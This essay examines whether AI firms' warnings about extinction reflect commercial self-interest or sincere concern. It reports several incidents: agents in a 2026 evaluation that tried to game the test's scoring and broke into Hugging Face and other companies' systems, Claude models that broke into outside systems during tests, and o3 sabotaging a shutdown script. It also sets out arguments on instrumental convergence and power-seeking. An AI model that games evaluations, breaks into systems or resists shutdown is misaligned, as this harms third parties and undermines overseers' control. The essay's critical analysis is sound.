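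The July break-in prompted most of what followed. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 28 July, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research but did not ask for a pause. *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (ARY News, 2026) reports that Altman, who did not sign, said in an interview that the industry might have to slow down, in a way that did not feel like "regulatory capture" or collusion.

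One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere when he resigned on 8 September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he believed the safety work could not withstand competitive pressure and that private companies should not make this decision alone. He suggested that preventing a race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also anticipated the claim that such warnings serve the companies' business, writing that people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by 2030 and that "this is not a marketing stunt".

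Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was now speeding up AI development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an agreement with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Some of the coordination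 would need legal help from the government, because competitors who agree to limit their products can break antitrust law.

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay almost at once. Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body.

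Sacks answered the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. He accused them of wanting a cartel and an approval process that would replace their liability for harm their products cause. If they waited for the government, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The American Conservative added that the burden would fall on newcomers and perhaps on open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Claude on price. Anthropic was then about ten weeks from going public.

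Sacks's test can't distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one, because a company that truly feared AI would also refuse to stop alone if it feared that a less careful rival would overtake it. His argument is stronger if only two companies matter, since they could reach an agreement, but Google's release of Gemini 4 that autumn made it doubtful that there was a "duopoly". Anthropic's continued release of new models after the essay does count against it. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting progress, which makes the promise hard to break.

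The endorsements fit poorly with the theory that Amodei wanted to freeze his competitors. A freeze helps whoever is ahead, yet Musk and Hassabis, whom Sacks left out of his duopoly, supported the idea. A defender of the theory could reply that followers also gain from a slowdown, because it gives them time to catch up. But if leaders and followers both gain, self-interest would explain any company's support, so that support is not evidence of a plot by one of them.

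### Fear before there was anything to sell

Several founders feared AI before they had an AI company. Legg wrote about the danger in 2008, two years before DeepMind existed, and Musk did so in 2014. Altman's blog posts from early 2015 are stronger evidence against a business motive, because he asked for government regulation in them when he had no AI company to protect.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei points to his work on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. The paper he links to, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Olah and others while at Google, is mostly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. It is good evidence of an early interest in safety but contains little about extinction.

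These dates rule out the idea that the founders invented the fear to sell products, but they don't show why a company repeats it now. A founder can hold a belief for years and start publicizing it when that helps the business.

### Investors and officials

The essay would have been a risky sales pitch. It might have forced Anthropic to amend its filing, accept a lower valuation or postpone its flotation, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", although OpenAI had not expected to be ready anyway.

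Investors hardly reacted to the warning. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion when Coxon resigned, and in early October prospective buyers still thought it might be worth that much. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that their estimates later fell to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion, after a briefing on Anthropic's finances and a drop in technology shares. The shares then sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares. At that price, the sale would have brought in about $1.9 billion. The founders had good reason to care about the share price, but there is no sign that the warning raised or lowered it.

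A warning in a prospectus also has a legal use. The securities lawyer John Coffee told Hindustan Times that proper disclosure limits a company's liability for fraud if a disaster occurs. This is a good reason to discount the frightening passages in Anthropic's filing, which its lawyers would have wanted in any case, but it doesn't explain a 3,800-word essay on a personal website.

Officials reacted more strongly. Earlier in the year, the government had already temporarily blocked new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, citing national security. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and Sacks told CBS News that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Congress was more receptive, but Mowshowitz quotes an observer of a Senate hearing on rogue AI who thought every senator there wanted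 new laws and much harsher liability for developers, which would hurt a company hoping to escape lawsuits.

### Staff who quit or signed

The July statement is weaker evidence of dissent than its length suggests. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories addressed the government rather than their employers, and two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise them. They also differed in what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned response to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

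Resignations are better evidence because people give something up when they resign. Coxon left shortly before a stock market flotation that would make thousands of his colleagues millionaires on paper. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Another Anthropic safety researcher had left earlier in 2026 to write poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

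Mowshowitz argues that these departures refute the marketing theory. He says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and the most worried people have to resign before they can speak. A company that wanted to spread fear, he reasons, would let them talk. But a company that used fear as marketing might still want to control what its staff said, and it would not choose the message "we have no plan". Hubinger's reply is therefore more useful evidence, because he gave it while employed at Anthropic and it damages the company's claim to be the careful one.

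Charles Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, suspects that Coxon's warning was less spontaneous than it looked, because a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. People who suddenly become famous often get such help, and it does not show that Anthropic arranged anything. Even if Coxon was sincere, that does not show that his former bosses are. Coxon says that executives tell him in private they are more afraid than they admit to the press, but we have only his word for it.

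### What the companies did about actual bills

If companies raised the alarm to get rules, we would expect them to support the rules when legislators wrote some. Mostly they did not.

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophes. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI did so even though Altman had asked Congress for licensing the year before, but the company said that such rules should be federal. Anthropic first asked for amendments that would weaken the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk said California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

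In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon supported the ban. OpenAI had already asked the White House to override state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

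California then passed SB 53, a milder law that makes developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas a company hoping to burden start-ups would want those duties to fall on smaller developers. Clark also criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act because its fines might threaten smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the version that became law in December 2025. That month xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, so Musk's support for SB 1047 did not mean his company supported regulation in general.

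The capture theory therefore fits Google and Meta badly, and OpenAI not much better, since all three usually fought state rules or tried to replace them. Anthropic is the only company whose record it could explain, and Sacks has offered new evidence. In October 2026 he wrote that an "Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress, with duties for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The leading models use about 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At recent chip rental prices, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost very roughly $15 million to $20 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Sacks adds that a business adapting an open model of that size would "presumably"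 inherit all the duties.

This is an opponent's account of a draft, and the threshold has an innocent explanation, because the European Union's AI Act already uses the same number. But Amodei publicly proposed rules for "frontier" companies. If Anthropic's lobbyists are asking for a threshold 100 times lower, with no exemption for small companies, that would be better evidence of regulatory capture than anything in the September essay.

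### Salesmen and believers

The business explanation works only if founders say more than they believe, whereas the ideological one works only if they believe what they say and would presumably go on believing it if it cost them money. A critic who uses both to explain the same statement contradicts himself. Wilcox comes close to this when he says that Anthropic has "wrapped its ambitions" in effective altruism and then asks whether such a dysfunctional worldview should guide American policy, since a philosophy that is only wrapping does not guide anything.

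Both explanations can be partly true of one company. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of such mixed motives in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same bans because they sold more when the shops were shut. Similarly, an AI company may employ both a researcher who is afraid of the models and a finance director who likes the effect of the warnings on competitors.

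The same founder may both sincerely fear AI and profit from warning about it. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He means this as a way to improve the industry, but such practices also help Anthropic hire, and Coxon was one of the people they attracted. A founder's sincere fear of AI could therefore help his company grow faster without anyone planning it. He might also find it easy to believe that the rules AI needs are the ones his company can best afford.

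Belief and self-interest could also affect different decisions. A founder's beliefs may determine whether the company asks for a law, while its lobbyists work out whom the law covers, when it takes effect and who pays. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which exempts smaller developers, seems to reflect belief, while the changes it sought to SB 1047 seem more like the ordinary caution of a company that expected to be regulated.

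## The case that the concern stands on its own merits

A person could come to fear advanced AI just from an argument that convinced them and some evidence for its premises, without joining a movement, taking a grant or owning shares in an AI company.

### Warnings before the movements

Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk in Manchester that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the idea from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who destroyed their machines because they feared how the machines would evolve.

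Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave a more exact reason for worry in 1960. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that learned to beat him, and Wiener concluded that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) places that line near the start of today's thinking about existential risk. Wiener also described what is now called the alignment problem, 40 years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. If we cannot interfere with such a machine once it is running, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

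I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of machines that improve themselves. In a 1965 paper he argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people can, so it would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

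The best-known objection is Samuel's reply to Wiener, published in *Science* within months. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own, so it can only carry out what its programmers intend. Another objection is that few researchers worked on the problem between 1965 and 2000, and the people who then revived interest in Good's paper were largely transhumanists and Yudkowsky's circle. Wang traces the present culture of AI safety to transhumanism as well as cybernetics. Without these movements, the concern might have remained obscure.

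### The argument in six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful modern versions of the argument in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its premises before criticising them. In plain words, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable price, AI systems that are very capable and that make and carry out plans.
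2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to give these systems the right goals than to build ones with wrong goals that still look good enough to use.
4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that do great damage.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third premise rests on two difficulties that researchers have seen in small systems. One is that designers reward something slightly different from what they want. In one simulation, an agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. The other is that a system can do well in training for the wrong reason. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to a place full of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

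The fourth premise rests on "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess will both do better with more computing power. Neither will succeed if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, so both have a reason to resist correction. A machine could have this reason without being conscious or hating anyone, which partly answers Samuel.

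Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%. This result is sensitive to small changes, since taking ten percentage points off each premise cuts it to about 1.6%. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Because he gave a number for each premise, a reader who disagrees can say which one is wrong, which is hard to do with a remark about extinction in an interview.

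Longtermism enters the argument only at the sixth premise, and the first five are enough to worry anyone who cares about people alive today. A 5% chance spread over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 is about 0.1% a year. If losing control meant death, which Carlsmith does not assume, that would be roughly nine times an American's yearly risk of dying in a road accident.

Carlsmith and Thorstad both have ties to effective altruism. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic. Thorstad used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which effective altruist donors helped fund. A critic who dismisses Carlsmith's argument because of where he worked would have to dismiss Thorstad, one of its best critics, on the same grounds.

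### Useful power and total power

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument moves from a modest claim to an extreme one. Power would plausibly help an agent achieve many different goals, but that doesn't mean the agent will pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. And an agent that does pursue some power may not want enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument requires many kinds of intelligent agent to seek that much power, and he thinks nobody has shown that they would.

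Some researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. The simplest case is easy to work out. Suppose an agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one permanent state, or carry on and choose among *k* other permanent states. If we assign the rewards at random, each of the *k* + 1 states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers to be switched off with probability

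1 / (*k* + 1).

With nine other states to choose from, that is 10%.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each later step. The E means an average over the reward functions the agent might have. They showed that if the futures open from one state include a copy of the futures open from another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make the first state more powerful as make the second so. Being switched off leaves a single future, so most shufflings favour staying on.

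Thorstad accepts the theorem but thinks it proves little about takeover. An agent in a good position to save the whales also has power in the theorem's sense. He also describes a trick he calls Dreamland, in which designers replace the "off" state with a huge set of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would then send the agent to Dreamland. If a clever agent would see through the trick, then counting its options does not predict what it will do.

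His last point is the strongest. Training is imperfect, but it does not make every possible set of values equally likely in an AI system. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and thinking of more crimes he could commit does not make him more likely to harm her.

This seems right about the theorem, but the fourth premise requires only that training sometimes goes badly wrong and that nobody notices in time. Thorstad grants that some wrong goals will escape detection, but he doubts that they will be bad enough, and points out that language models understand morality far better than the agents in the older examples. He tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it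 would do this, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently during a long task.

### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, is the most important evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test so that they could cheat. They also got into other companies' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI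 to suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the staff on call let the test go on.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the break-in before it knew whose model was responsible. We therefore do not have to rely on safety researchers or OpenAI for the basic facts, and Hugging Face could not have made the announcement to promote OpenAI's model.

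The incident is good evidence for the third premise. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill at hacking, but the agents pursued the score instead, much as the earlier agent put a bucket over its head. The incident is also some evidence for the fourth premise, because the agents gained unauthorized access to computers as a means of getting that score. It also weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could surely have explained why breaking into a stranger's network is wrong.

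The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems would seek control over humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that what might happen to people or to the agents themselves influenced their behavior. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and set them a hacking task, so an attack was closer to their instructions than it would be for a model answering customers' emails. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues against calling this a "rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system let them do. Better containment would probably have stopped them, but Claude models also broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests, so one company's carelessness cannot be the whole explanation.

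The evidence on resistance to correction is more direct. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit whose director used to work at Anthropic, gave several models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then ran a similar test on Google's Gemini. They found that it stopped resisting once they made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the task.

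Their result suggests that Gemini had misjudged its priorities and had no wish to survive, which makes the behaviour less sinister and easier to fix. However, instrumental convergence predicts that even a system with no such wish will avoid shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from finishing something else, and that is apparently what happened. The remaining disagreement is about scale, since clear instructions may be enough for a model doing maths problems but not for one that runs a company's computers for months.

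### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are the best-known academics who share the concern. Hinton and Bengio did much of the work behind modern neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The three differ in their ties to the transhumanist and longtermist movements.

Hinton has no known grant from the movements' donors. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. He does have personal connections to the movements. OpenAI's co-founder Sutskever was his student, and in 2015 the *New Yorker* reported a conversation at a meeting in London between Hinton and Bostrom, the movements' leading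 philosopher. Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that governments would use it to terrorise people. He continued his research for another eight years. In 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the danger, and said that he had changed his mind about the date. He had been struck by how well language models worked, and by the ability of a model's copies to share what each one learns. This new evidence, rather than his contact with Bostrom, seems to have alarmed him.

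Bengio's case is less clear. Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, and he became publicly alarmed about extinction only in 2023. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI, with money from donors including Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commission, and in March 2026 he told Canadian MPs that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". The 2017 grant could have influenced him, but six years is a long delay, and like Hinton, he attributes his alarm to AI improving much faster than he had expected.

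Russell was concerned about AI before Open Philanthropy funded his work. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, ends with the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. In 2016 he founded a centre at Berkeley to work on the problem, and Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million. The donor picked a scientist who was already worried, although the money certainly helped him to train others.

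One objection is that skill at designing neural networks does not make someone good at predicting the end of the world. The experts also disagree. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the fear for years. This disagreement leaves the question open, but it does show that people can know the technology as well as anyone alive and still fear it, even with no grant at stake.

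### Surveys of AI researchers

Famous scientists may not be typical, so the views of ordinary researchers matter too. The newest big survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In December 2024 her team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 10% answered. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

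The respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This would include a world in which people survive but permanently lose control. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

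In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey had 2,778 respondents and a 15% response rate. Open Philanthropy, which had supported AI Impacts for years, helped pay for it.

A critic could therefore suspect the survey of producing what its funders wanted. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. This reply is weak, since funding might be easy to find because donors like the results. She has better evidence on whether worried people were more likely to answer. The invitation did not mention risk, and the team paid people to take part. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.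 The median was also 5% among those who had given the topic little or no thought.

Self-selection can still have a large effect. When researchers put a similar question to people arriving at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. We can avoid this problem by counting only the published AI researchers who replied to AI Impacts. About 760 of them put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. That is less than 4% of the addresses on the list, so it doesn't show that most researchers hold this view, but it is far too many people to be a small circle around a few founders.

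The exact percentages are also uncertain because survey answers can depend on how a question is framed. The same respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the answer was 2098, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complain that asking researchers about extinction at all promotes the idea.

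Most researchers also worry more about other harms than about extinction. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals. Another survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, let more than 4,000 researchers name their main concern in their own words, and just 3% named existential risk. Its response rate was only 4%. The two findings are compatible, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of disaster in some distant decade and worry more about what is happening now. But they fit badly with any company's claim that extinction is the profession's chief concern. The AI Impacts respondents were also evenly split on the pace of development, with 34% most hopeful about a faster pace and 34% about a slower one.

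Smaller studies since then have had similar results. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, after the summer's incidents. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half nevertheless expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, apparently citing the same survey. With 103 respondents, these figures could easily be off by ten points.

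In another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025 and saw the group's answers between rounds. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" included any loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may know more about the newest models, or may have absorbed their colleagues' beliefs, and the interviews don't show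 which. One of the interviewers, David Krueger, also has an interest, since he runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

### The public

Americans were worried about extinction before Coxon's resignation or the campaign against effective altruism. YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control.

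By September 2026 the pollster David Shor had found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. His question was milder than YouGov's, so we cannot read the difference as a trend. Mowshowitz reports that Shor also found AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. Many people who say AI may destroy humanity evidently do not treat it as an emergency.

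These polls are poor evidence that AI is dangerous, because most respondents know little about how it works and have seen many films about killer machines. The polls measure only how widely voters share the fear, whatever its source.

### Whether outsiders caught the idea

A critic can accept all this and still argue that the outsiders got their fear from the network, through Bostrom's book or through research and journalism that the movements' donors funded.

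The order of events supports this reply only weakly. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Open Philanthropy had taken up AI safety only the year before, so its grants can hardly explain that answer, but *Superintelligence* had been out for two years and may have had some effect. The median was still 5% in 2023, although the donors had spent heavily in the meantime. It doubled to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, when models improved quickly and the warnings got far more publicity, and either could be the cause.

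In a survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the central term in the movement's argument, as Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports. Most of those who agreed therefore had not got their concern from the movement's technical writing, though they could have picked it up second-hand. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the fewest such terms. Learning the argument may have persuaded the others, or they may have looked it up because they were already worried.

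Almost everyone in AI has encountered the concern, so we cannot compare researchers who have heard of it with researchers who haven't. But exposure alone often failed to persuade. Karnofsky knew Yudkowsky's argument well in 2011 and turned down his institute, and Hinton talked to Bostrom eight years before he raised the alarm. If a network had simply been passing on a belief, we would expect people to adopt it soon after contact. Hinton's delay fits better with his having known the argument and waited for evidence that its first premise was true.

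### Informed people who are unconvinced

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction are unscientific because nobody can prove or disprove them. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims need to be falsifiable so that they do not become religious arguments. Her employer campaigns for attention to present harms, so she has her own reasons to want the subject changed. Her objection is fair to anyone who announces a percentage without giving reasons, but less fair to Carlsmith's argument, because researchers can test several of his premises. For example, the third premise would look much weaker now if capable agents had always kept to their instructions when a forbidden shortcut was available.

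Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the common story in which AI causes extinction by designing a lethal virus. He told Scripps News that someone with a design must still carry out many delicate steps in the right order, and that one mistake ruins the result. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, answered that a clever system could trick people in a laboratory into doing the work. Larsen's reply addresses AI's inability to do the physical work itself, but not the difficulty of the biology. Xing's point is a good reason to lower the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, which has the least evidence, and to distrust confident dates. It doesn't apply to other routes to extinction, such as a gradual loss of control over computers everyone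 depends on.

Some older objections are weaker now than when they were made. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects dozens of them. It is a useful catalogue but not a neutral one, since it sorts sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Andrew Ng, who has led AI work at Google and Baidu, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman likened safety research to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Both were saying, in effect, that it was too early. That was reasonable at the time, but it is a poor reason to ignore the problem now that agents do long tasks by themselves and researchers can test them.

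An objection that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in 2014 has held up better. He argued that people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with the far harder task of building a machine with a will of its own, which is close to what Samuel told Wiener. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had enough will to plan together and pursue a goal for days, but that does not show that they had anything like the lasting ambitions a takeover would need.

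Rohin Shah of DeepMind made one of the more hopeful arguments from inside the movements in 2019, when he put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and he expected people to learn from the smaller failures. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of that kind, and OpenAI has since said that it will pace its models' capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up. But its staff had received a warning on 27 June and let the test continue, so Shah's optimism depends on companies learning faster than OpenAI did in that case.

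## What each explanation predicts

The companies' talk of extinction could come from a shared ideology, donors' money, commercial advantage, or arguments and evidence about AI. Each explanation is a claim about what caused a belief, so before comparing them we need to know when a belief's origin counts against it.

### When a belief's origin matters

Logic textbooks call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief true or false by where it came from. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study indicated that she would otherwise lose. Her poor motive doesn't make her position wrong. Similarly, Bostrom's 1996 message to the Extropians is not evidence about whether an AI agent will resist being switched off.

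But the origin of a belief sometimes matters. If a woman with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat in daylight from a few feet away, the way she formed her belief is an excellent reason to accept it. If she had asked a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, she would have no reason to believe it, because the toy could have given the same answer wherever the cat was. The difference is whether the cause of the belief tracks its truth, which roughly means that she would have believed something else if the facts had been different.

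The philosopher Guy Kahane calls a cause that fails this test an "off-track process". *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2021) illustrates the idea with Freud's theory that belief in God comes from inherited, repressed guilt over a prehistoric crime. Few scientists take the theory seriously, but if it were true, it would undermine religious belief, because repressed guilt has no connection with whether God exists.

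A sound debunking argument therefore needs a true account of what caused the belief and a reason to think that this cause doesn't tend to produce true beliefs. Critics of the AI companies have worked mostly on the first part. The White House memo, for example, correctly reported Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, but the marriage alone doesn't meet the second requirement, because people can learn true things from a spouse.

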